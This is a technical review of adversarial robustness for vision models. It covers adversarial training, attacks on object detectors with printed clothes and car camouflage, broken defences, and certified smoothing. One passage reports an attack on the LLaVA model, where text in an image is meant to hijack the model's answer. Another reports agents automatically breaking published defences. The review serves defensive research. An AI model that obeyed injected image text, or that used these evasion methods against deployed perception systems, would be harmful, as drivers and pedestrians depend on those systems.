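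The accuracy gap to a standard model of the same architecture is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. Only two of the models beat their standard counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. But 94 of the 184 architecture matches are approximate, because nobody had published a standard result for the exact network. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the average gap on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5 to 14.0 points, while the average gaps on CIFAR-10 rose slightly. All the ImageNet matches are exact.

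Some of the approximations probably make the gap look too small. Many of the strongest models use WideResNet-70-16, for which Bunzel substitutes a smaller network with a clean accuracy of 95.3 percent. WideResNet-28-10 is also much smaller than the 70-16 network but is listed at 96.0 percent, so the large network's own standard result would probably be higher than 95.3 percent.

The averages also reflect the history of the field more than its current state. The 98 CIFAR-10 models include four with a robust accuracy below 2 percent, which no developer would choose, and a network designed to allow proofs of robustness, with a clean accuracy of only 44.7 percent. WideResNet-28-10 allows a more current comparison because it appears on the leaderboard in both standard and robust versions. The robust version with the best clean accuracy, from 2023, reaches 93.7 percent, which is 2.3 points below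 Bunzel's standard figure and 1.1 points below RobustBench's. However, it was trained on ten million generated images, which might also have improved a standard network.

The accuracy gap between robust models and the best standard model reflects differences in size and training data as well as adversarial training. On ImageNet, the best standard model is Google's CoCa, which scores 91.0 percent and learned from billions of images. Bunzel tried to separate out models that used extra data, but the same 91.0 percent tops both lists, and Bunzel warns that the labels used for filtering are imperfect. The comparison is still relevant to a buyer, who would otherwise choose the best standard model that fits on the available hardware, whatever its architecture. Bunzel's ten most robust ImageNet models average 13.1 points below CoCa, and the ten on CIFAR-100 average 21.2 points below the best standard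 model there.

Combining a robust network with a more accurate one can narrow the gap. Two CIFAR-10 entries blend the outputs of such a pair and reach 95.2 percent clean accuracy with 68 to 70 percent robust accuracy. They are slightly more accurate on clean images than RobustBench's standard network, but they have to run two networks on every image.

### How common attacks would have to be

Bunzel deliberately does not combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, since their relative importance depends on the use. With an assumption about how often attacks happen, however, the averages give a break-even point. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, g the clean accuracy lost and b the accuracy gained under attack. If an error on an attacked input costs c times as much as any other error, adversarial training breaks even when

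(1 − q) · g = q · c · b, or q = g / (g + c·b)

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model loses 7.59 points of accuracy on clean images. If attacks always fool the standard model, adversarial training gains 53.44 points on attacked images. When all errors count equally, it therefore reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than 7.59/61.03 of inputs, or about one in eight. If an error on an attacked input counts 100 times as much, the break-even point falls to 0.14 percent, or about one input in 700.

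The same formula gives very different answers for other models and baselines:

| Comparison | g | b | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, attacked errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 average, same architecture | 7.59 | 53.44 | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| ImageNet average, same architecture | 8.52 | 46.69 | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| CIFAR-100 average, same architecture | 17.47 | 32.12 | 35.2% | 0.54% |
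| CIFAR-10 leader, RobustBench's standard network | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| CIFAR-10 leader, best standard model | 5.82 | 73.71 | 7.3% | 0.08% |

The choice of robust model matters a great deal. Replacing the average CIFAR-10 model with the current leader lowers the break-even point about eightfold if RobustBench's standard network is the alternative. (That network is much smaller than the leader, so this comparison flatters adversarial training.)

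The factor of 100 needs a justification, because running a stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not an attacker caused it. The best argument is that an attacker can choose where and when the error happens, such as at a busy junction, while ordinary errors occur mostly on unclear images and in places where they do little harm. Still, 100 is only an illustration. If attackers altered one road sign in a million, the average CIFAR-10 figures imply that an attacked error would have to be about 142,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one for adversarial training to be worth the lost accuracy. Comparing the leader with RobustBench's standard network still gives a factor of about 15,000. Since nobody has traced a crash to an adversarial example, a rate anywhere near one sign in 700 is hard to believe. The rate could be much higher at a border checkpoint, where a smuggler or impostor has a direct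 reason to attack.

The calculation also assumes that every attack stays within ε and always fools the standard model, and both assumptions favour adversarial training. Most of the printed patterns that researchers tried on commercial cars had no effect, and adversarial training adds no protection against an attack that would have failed anyway. If it prevented errors on only 5 percent of attacked inputs, the break-even attack rate for CIFAR-10 would be 60 percent when errors under attack count the same as other errors, and 1.5 percent when they count 100 times as much. If it prevented none, no attack rate would justify the lost accuracy. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit of adversarial training, which is that attackers may give up once they know that a model is harder to fool.

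### What scale contributes

Larger networks are more robust when everything else stays the same. Three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench from 2021 use the same training method and 100 million generated images each. The smallest network has a robust accuracy of 58.5 percent, the middle one 63.4 and the largest 66.1.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the current CIFAR-10 leader, varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of generated training data. They found that robustness keeps rising but levels off near 90 percent. According to the summary of their work in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, part of the reason is that some attacked images also fool people. At 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can apparently make a picture stop looking like its label.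 A model that gives a different answer for such a picture has not really made a mistake, so 100 percent is the wrong target on this benchmark.

Even 90 percent is far off. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025), which Bartoldson co-wrote, cites the 2024 results as evidence that scaling up current adversarial training is highly inefficient and that the field needs a new approach.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested whether scale alone makes ordinary models robust. It attacked 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with six kinds of visible change, including geometric masks, added objects, blur and artistic styles. The attacks did not use the models' gradients or limit the size of the changes, so the results are weak evidence about robustness within ε. Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success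 rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Each estimate includes some of the other factor's effect, because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

On the fitted line for data, the attack success rate falls from about 36 percent for a model trained on 1.2 million images to 23 percent for one trained on 22 billion. At that pace, halving the 23 percent rate would take roughly 90 trillion images. Data quality seems to matter more than quantity. Attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3 percent of the time, although some close rivals had about 155 times as much training data. Its developers selected its training images carefully, while several models trained on unfiltered web images did worse than their size would suggest.

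A developer can also use more computation when the model is running. Some models that take both images and text write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning had made them harder to mislead with text, but it gave only limited protection against altered images. McDonald and colleagues cite a test in which altered pictures made for another company's models fooled OpenAI's o1-v 46 percent of the time, and 39 percent of the time with the most reasoning tested.

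McDonald and colleagues suspected that extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with no, some and extensive adversarial training. Each picture contained text meant to take over the model's answer, and a PGD attack altered the pixels to strengthen the text's effect. The researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. After 300 attack steps, the version without adversarial training still gave the attacker's answer. The instruction made almost no difference to the version with some training. For the version with extensive training, it raised the attacker's loss from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the attack was much further from succeeding. Each result is an average of only two runs, but the ordering fits the hypothesis.

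On this evidence, extra reasoning adds to adversarial training and cannot replace it. It is also too slow for a car's basic perception.

### Changes the model did not train on

Fog is a useful test for a driving model because it is common and occurs without an attacker. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4 percent correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0, 31.1 and 38.8 percent correctly. A car maker that chose one of these three for its resistance to attacks would have ended up with a model that was much less accurate in heavy fog.

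Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across all the types of noise, blur and weather in the same test set. In RobustBench's ranking for these corruptions, the standard network scores 73.5 percent and a large adversarially trained one scores 82.8 percent. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image distortions without attacks, scores up to 89.1 percent and keeps a clean accuracy of 95.8 percent. On ImageNet, the only listed network adversarially trained against per-pixel changes scores 36.1 percent, less than the 39.5 percent of a smaller standard network. A developer concerned mainly with weather and dirty lenses has better options than adversarial training.

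Robustness also transfers unevenly between attacks. In the study of training data, three copies of a standard ResNet-50 received further training on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. They became robust to masks with new shapes, but not to masks in new colours. Six volunteers shown masked pictures from ten categories got more than 93 percent right at every level of difficulty. A defence trained on stickers might fail in the same way if an attacker changed the stickers' colour, though stickers, unlike these masks, completely hide part of a sign.

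A model's accuracy under attack can fall when the limit on the attacker's changes is defined differently. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. This is apparently the extra accuracy the models lose when the attacker can choose between several kinds of limit, such as one on the change to each pixel and one on the total change.

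### Unequal protection and missing conditions

A model's robust accuracy is an average over categories, and results can differ widely between them. Croce and colleagues include fairness, meaning equal performance across groups of inputs, among the properties that robust training may affect. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so a score of 73.7 percent could mean that all ten are close to 74, or that nine average 82 and the tenth is at zero. For a sign classifier with 50 equally common categories, failing on every attacked stop sign would lower the average by at most two points. A car maker would therefore need separate results for stop signs and pedestrians before relying on an overall score.

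Croce and colleagues also found that robust classifiers are significantly underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their predicted probabilities would imply. In a classifier this is harmless as long as the right category still ranks first. But a detector discards boxes below a set confidence, so if robust detectors are also underconfident, they could miss real pedestrians even without an attack. Engineers could lower the threshold, at the risk of more false detections. The benchmark can't measure this problem because every picture has exactly one label and the model never has to decide whether an object is present.

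Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary for a car, since an attacker at the roadside can't edit individual pixels. None of the rankings tests models against a printed sticker, a projected pattern or a piece of metal in a suitcase, so a model's rank may not predict how well it would resist these attacks.

The rankings also treat each image separately, while a car's camera records the same object in many frames. How well a robust model protects the car depends on whether its errors are scattered across those frames or come in long runs, which the benchmark does not measure.

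## Adversarial training on driving and security tasks

Most published robust models are image classifiers that resist small changes to every pixel. A car or a surveillance camera needs an object detector, and an attacker is more likely to use a printed pattern. For adversarial training, the developer therefore has to decide which of the detector's errors to provoke and where in the image to place the attack.

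### A detector's competing losses

A classifier has one loss for an attacker to raise, while an object detector has at least two, one for the category of each object and one for the position of its box. Ordinary training minimises their sum. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of these two losses with respect to the image and found that they differed in size and often pointed in different directions.

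Suppose an image has only two pixels. Brightening the first by one unit raises the category loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 1. Brightening the second by one unit lowers the category loss by 1 and raises the box loss by 2. An attack on the sum of the two losses brightens both pixels, which raises the category loss by 2 and the box loss by 1. An attack on the category loss alone brightens the first and darkens the second, which raises the category loss by 4 and lowers the box loss by 3. The joint attack raises the total more, but a detector that gets the category wrong has failed even if it places the box well. A detector trained only on joint attacks would be less prepared for an attacker who targets one kind of error.

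Zhang and Wang therefore take one fast gradient step on each loss separately and train on whichever altered image has the higher total loss. Real losses conflict less than those in the example. The two tasks share most of the network, and an attack on either loss made both outputs worse.

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on clean images, also found that attacking the total loss worked poorly. Besides the losses for category and position, YOLO detectors have a third loss for whether a box contains an object. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) argues that attacking this third loss is more likely to damage the category and position predictions as well. This loss is also the obvious target for an attack meant to hide objects from the detector.

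Early adversarially trained detectors lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, according to *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022). Later developers reduced this drop by starting from a network already trained adversarially on ImageNet. For a standard set of pedestrian photographs, *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed people and false detections. A standard detector scored 96.2. Zhang and Wang's method scored 92.3 without the robust starting network, and a newer method scored 95.9 with it. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, because nobody had published a robust starting network for its custom design.

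### Where to put the patch

Because a patch is limited in area but not in colour, the training objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over δ and M of L(θ, x + M·δ, y) ]

where the mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. PGD can improve the colours δ, but it can't move the mask, so the attack needs a separate search for the position.

In 2020, two groups developed searches for damaging patch positions on images given to classifiers. According to Li and colleagues, Wu and colleagues spent t steps finding a position and then k PGD steps optimising the patch there, while Rao and colleagues tried t positions before each of the k steps. With t and k both set to ten, the first method takes 20 passes through the network per image and the second takes 110. A street scene with five objects needs five patches, which raises the totals to 100 and 550. Li and colleagues call the early results against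 patches promising, but left both methods out of their comparison because the methods are so hard to adapt to detectors.

Instead of searching, PBCAT places a square at a random point within an object's box, divides it into 64 tiles and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to changes. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, with an ε of 4/255. A single backward pass updates both the attack and the network's weights. Training one detector took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for training on the noise alone. The patches were milder than real ones, since they could change each pixel by at most 64 brightness levels.

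Li and colleagues then attacked the trained detectors in software, with full access to each one. They used the patch attack of Thys and colleagues and two attacks that cover a person's clothes, one with a repeating pattern and one with a pattern that imitates camouflage. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

| Detector and attack | Standard training | Training on faint noise | PBCAT |
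|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, repeating pattern | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, camouflage | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS, repeating pattern | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| FCOS, camouflage | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, patch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR, repeating pattern | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| DN-DETR, camouflage | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

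PBCAT did best in every row, although its training never included patterned clothes. On the pedestrian photographs, it lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by only 0.8 points. Training on faint noise, the usual kind of adversarial training, was unreliable. It helped Faster R-CNN a lot, but made FCOS worse against the patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against either kind of clothing.

Developers can't assume that training a detector on the expected attack will make it resist that attack. Faster R-CNN trained on square patches without the noise scored 35.4 against the patch attack and less than 2 against the clothes, about as weak as a standard detector. Adding the noise raised the score against the patch to 72.8. Making the training patches larger didn't prepare the detector for clothes either. In a version with 16 tiles, doubling the width of the square lowered the score against the patch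 from 78.3 to 63.4 and against the repeating pattern from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches hide so much of a person that the detector has too little left to learn from.

### Clothes made for the defended detector

Software tests leave out the effects of printing, folds and lighting. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people wearing them while turning in a circle. They tested a Faster R-CNN trained on faint noise (ε = 4/255). An attack counted as successful in each frame where the detector did not find the person with more than 50 percent confidence.

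| Clothes designed against | Standard detector evaded | Adversarially trained detector evaded |
|---|---|---|
| The standard detector | 96.1% | 5.5% |
| The adversarially trained detector | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| Both, and a third defended detector | 96.1% | 64.8% |

Adversarial training is an excellent defence against an attacker who knows only the standard detector, but most of the protection disappears if the attacker has a copy of the adversarially trained one. Each figure apparently comes from only 128 frames, but the gap between 5.5 and 76.6 percent is far too large to be explained by the choice of frames. It is less certain whether the result would hold for more people.

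The table leaves out an intermediate case that may be the most realistic, in which an attacker who can't obtain a building's detector trains their own robust detector and designs clothes to fool it. Attacks built on adversarially trained models tend to transfer better than others, and here the clothes made for the adversarially trained detector also hid people from the standard one in 68.0 percent of frames. The success rate against a separately trained robust detector could lie anywhere between the two extremes.

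These clothes also cast doubt on how far PBCAT's results extend. Both groups tested the same published noise-trained detector. It scored 30.5 and 39.6 against Li and colleagues' two clothing attacks, but only 6.0 in software against Zhang and colleagues' pattern, which didn't have to look natural. Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, but it might lose a similar share of its advantage.

For their physical check, Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four videos supplied by the inventors of the two clothing attacks. It found the wearers in most frames. The inventors had made the clothes before PBCAT existed, so this check corresponds to the 5.5 percent case, not the 76.6 percent one. Li and colleagues argue that software tests are enough because printing usually weakens an attack. It often does, but a defence can also lose its advantage in physical tests. An image-cleaning method that did best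 in software against Zhang and colleagues' combined clothes ranked only fifth of nine when they wore the printed version.

### A repaired bird's-eye view

Many driving systems merge images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, presented a camouflage for a whole car that attacks this map. They rendered each simulated scene with and without the car, then optimised the paint until the part of the map around the car looked as if the car weren't there.

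The camouflage also worked outside the simulator. Lyu and colleagues printed it, stuck it on a full-size Audi and tested it against three models they had not optimised it for. On average, it hid the car in 51.2 percent of the cases where the models had detected the car in normal paint.

The models were fine-tuned to repair them, using 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car with different camera set-ups from those in the test. The five BEVFormer models, which detect objects, are scored on average precision, and the other three, which mark out areas on the map, are scored on overlap with the true vehicle area. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

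| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 |
| Cross-View Transformer (CVT) | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 |
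| SinBEVT | 0.570 | 0.273 | 0.549 |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost completely and CVT recovered most of its loss, but BEVFormer-small regained less than half and BEVFormer-tiny about a quarter.

Lyu and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the 500 samples all show the same finished camouflage, whereas in the usual method the attack changes as the model learns. They report no test with a new camouflage optimised against the repaired models, so the table shows resistance only to a known pattern. A model could achieve these scores by learning that this pattern means "car", and it might still fail to detect a car painted differently.

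Part of the recovery may also be unrelated to the attack, because the camouflaged samples probably helped the models adjust to the simulator. The models originally learned from real photographs and did poorly on simulated images. BEVFormer-base scored only 0.309 on normally painted cars in the simulator, until training on 500 ordinary simulated samples raised its score to 0.618. Lift-Splat-Shoot scored higher on camouflaged cars after fine-tuning than it had on normally painted ones before. Lyu and colleagues give no scores for normally painted cars after the repair, so whether it made everyday detection worse is unknown.

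Resistance to one known pattern is still useful. If someone published a camouflage that fooled a popular car's software, the manufacturer could send out a repaired model in an update. As with antivirus updates, an attacker could then respond with a new pattern.

### Against the alternatives on driving tasks

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversarial training with five alternatives on two tasks. In the first, OpenPilot's vision model estimated the distance to the car ahead in recorded videos, and the attack altered only the area around that car. In the second, the task was to detect stop signs with YOLOv8. Three of the alternatives process the image before the model receives it, by blurring it, reducing its colour depth or randomly resizing and padding it. The fourth uses a diffusion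 model to clean the image. The fifth, contrastive learning, trains a model to represent two versions of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently.

The table gives the average distance error under Auto-PGD and the share of stop signs found under two other attacks. A positive error means the car ahead appears farther away than it is.

| Defence | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Signs found, fast gradient attack | Signs found, sticker attack |
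|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 61.0% | 83.8% |
| Median blurring | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | 75.0% | 83.6% |
| Reduced colour depth | 28.9 m | 0.9 m | 63.4% | 83.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | 70.5% | 81.3% |
| Contrastive learning | not tested | not tested | 52–59% | 79–100% |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | 95.2% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion cleaning | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 94.0% | 90.0% |

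(The ranges for contrastive learning cover models trained on different kinds of altered images.)

Adversarial training and diffusion cleaning were clearly the best defences. Diffusion cleaning took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. Adversarial training adds no delay, so it is the only one of the two that a car could use today. The adversarially trained stop-sign detector missed fewer signs under the sticker attack, but its average precision fell from 89.0 to 82.0.

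Chen and colleagues also report that the adversarially trained model had an average error of −43.0 metres under random noise at 60 to 80 metres, which they interpret as over-defence at long range. Under the three real attacks, its average errors at the same range were all below 1.5 metres. The −43.0 metre figure is so large and isolated that it may be a mistake in the data, so it is weak evidence of a general problem with distant cars.

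A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Chen and colleagues apparently built the altered images once, against the original models, and reused them to test the retrained ones. This test seems lenient. Training only on random noise reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 7.4 metres, nearly as much as adversarial training on all the attacks did. Random noise is a poor substitute for a worst-case attack, so almost any retraining probably changes the model enough to make old adversarial images less effective. Running a new attack on each retrained model could produce a very different ranking.

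Training on a single attack could make a detector more vulnerable to another. The detector trained on sticker examples had an average precision of 40.8 under the fast gradient attack, compared with 72.7 for the detector without adversarial training. Training on a mix of attacks avoided this, but that model was tested only on kinds of attack it had seen in training.

### Contrastive training for traffic signs

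Contrastive learning helped little with stop signs in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but developers can combine it with adversarial training. In the first stage, which requires no labels, the attacker alters one of two versions of each picture to make their representations as different as possible, and the model learns to make them similar again. In the second stage, the developer fine-tunes the model on labelled adversarial examples for a particular task.

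*RPF-MAD* (2025) applies this approach to a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. It adds examples from many attacks to the first stage, and adds a term to the second stage that keeps signs of the same kind close together in the model's representation and different kinds far apart. The paper reports average gains over earlier methods of 1.5 percentage points in clean accuracy and 2.6 points in robust accuracy. The best model reached 78.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

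The extra term seems to account for much of the benefit, because without it, models from the new first stage did not consistently beat conventionally trained ones.

*RPF-MAD* also claims protection against unknown attacks, and it tests six attacks left out of the first stage. But the model adapts to a few labelled adversarial examples before it is scored, and a car that meets an unfamiliar sticker would have no such examples. A composite measure, which weighs robust accuracy gained against clean accuracy lost, rose from 8.8 to 30.8 percent. The paper focuses on digital attacks on pictures of single signs, so it provides no evidence about printed stickers or about finding the sign in a street scene.

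### Faces and shared vision encoders

Patterned eyeglass frames are a patch with a fixed shape and position, so patch-based training is a natural candidate for face recognition too, but evidence for it is harder to find than for pedestrian detection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists eight robust-training methods for vision, none for face recognition. The list also omits PBCAT, so it is incomplete, and three of the methods train detectors to handle fog or haze, not attacks.

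Two entries on the list protect vision encoders, the networks that turn an image into a numerical representation for other software to use. Many models that answer questions about images combine a ready-made encoder, often CLIP, with a language model, and an attacker can exploit this shared encoder. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes work in which images altered using CLIP also fooled other large models at a high rate.

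Making a shared encoder robust could protect every model built on it. TeCoA, from 2023, fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images so that it still matches them to the right text labels. Robust CLIP, from 2024, uses no labels and trains the encoder to represent an attacked image much as the original encoder represented the clean one. A developer can then replace the old encoder without retraining the language model. In McDonald and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA, extensive adversarial training made an attack much harder, which suggests that the protection can extend to the model's answers.

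*RPF-MAD* tested four attacks on traffic-sign classifiers. The attacks need access only to the public encoder on which a developer built the classifier. One fooled an undefended classifier every time. After robust training, the four attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time on average, though an earlier defence had already reached 1.6 percent.

Neither TeCoA nor Robust CLIP was designed for driving, and the survey lists general image collections such as ImageNet as their test data. Driving software is moving towards models that take in images and language and output actions. Lyu and colleagues call the effect of camouflage on these models an open question.

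### Retrained models at a distance and in motion

Adversarially trained person detectors and traffic-sign classifiers kept only part of their accuracy when tested against newly optimised attacks. The largest recoveries, in the bird's-eye-view and distance experiments, came from tests with patterns or kinds of attack used in training. In all of these studies, the retrained models processed stored images or video and did not control a vehicle.

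Zhang and colleagues found that most defences became harder to evade as a person moved away from the camera, but the adversarially trained detector did not. They attribute this to its weakness at detecting small objects. A car has to detect a stop sign while it still has room to brake, so a defence that protects nearby objects but finds fewer distant ones could leave the car less time to stop, even without an attack.

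Distance errors can also lead to larger ones. In Chen and colleagues' videos, Auto-PGD made the undefended model overestimate distances by about 8 metres when the car ahead was 20 to 80 metres away, and by 34.5 metres when it was closer. A car that overestimates the gap may move closer, into the range where the attack is strongest. Mixed adversarial training reduced the close-range error to 5.8 metres, which is still more than a quarter of a 20-metre gap. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car would recover or keep moving closer, because the frames of a recorded video don't change in response to the model's estimates.

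## Other defences and how they fare against informed attackers

The adversarially trained person detector resisted nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' adversarial clothes until they designed a set specifically to fool it. Rival defences need the same test, known as an adaptive attack. Many researchers used to skip this test or run a weak version, and their defences often failed when others ran it properly.

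### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had all claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the defences worked mainly by denying the attacker a useful gradient, which stops PGD but leaves the model's errors in place.

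Some defences passed the image through a step with no slope, such as rounding every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. But the rounded image looks much like the original, so the attacker can apply the rounding and then compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. Other defences added randomness, which made each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages over many random draws, as Athalye had done with changing views of the printed turtle. In a third group, the gradient had to pass through so many repeated computations that it vanished or exploded, so the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the repetition.

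Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits their inventors had set. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of about 8/255 per pixel, four of the defences had 0 to 9 percent accuracy under attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47 percent.

The study also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that a single-step attack does better than one with many steps. Another is that an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, even though it could replace the whole image, such as swapping a stop sign for a picture of a dog. Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case,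 and that defences which inject random noise often owe their apparent robustness to hidden gradients.

### Thirteen more defences

Almost no researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to see whether better testing had produced better defences. They broke all thirteen, and found that most of the defences added no robustness. All but one of the teams that built them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

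The attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it. One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image then changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point is almost useless. An attacker can get around this by averaging the output over many nearby points, which smooths out the jumps.

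After these failures, the main argument for adversarial training was that it had survived. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack dropped only from 47 percent in the 2018 tests to 44.0 percent with AutoAttack, while rival methods fell to almost nothing. The likely reason is that adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient. Attacks on these networks run normally and already succeed on about half the images, so there are fewer new errors for a better attack to cause. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that kept any advantage under adaptive testing, but also calls its performance poor. The argument shows that the measured robustness is real, but not that it is enough for a car or extends to stickers.

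### AI systems that test defences

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded nobody could do because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the description and code of a defence and asked for a program that defeats it. Together, the strongest agents broke 37 percent of the real defences and 87 percent of a set of simplified versions written for teaching. Individually, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, broke 13 percent of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4, from 2025, broke 30 percent. Models have improved a great deal since, so current agents can probably break more.

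When Carlini and colleagues assembled the benchmark, they found 211 suitably varied papers with public code but could get the code for only 46 of them to run. Most of the failures were due to outdated software or missing instructions. Outsiders can't easily check a defence whose code doesn't run. Carlini and colleagues also count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

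Automated attacks make testing cheaper for a car maker before a model's release. They also make it cheaper for an attacker afterwards.

### Randomised smoothing

Certified defences avoid the contest between attacker and defender, because they rely on a proof. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used kind, since it works with a network of any size or design. It takes three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each, with standard deviation σ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
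2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network that can cope with noise.
3. Return the label that most copies received, or abstain if the vote is too close.

A small adversarial change moves all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the noise is much larger than the change, the altered copies look statistically almost the same as the unaltered ones, so the vote can't shift far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change smaller than

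R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In the worst case, a total change of 0.3 lowers the winner's share of the vote from 90 to 75 percent, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50 percent, a tie. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

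The true probabilities are unknown, so the software estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 kilometres. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

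Predicting a label without certifying it is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, or about two metres of travel, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images. If all 100 copies agree, they can also support a small certificate, with a radius of about 1.5σ, or 0.75 at the noise level in the example.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a guarantee at the stated radius. It has risen considerably on ImageNet:

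| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019, best noise level for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | not given | 19% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fixed noise of 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
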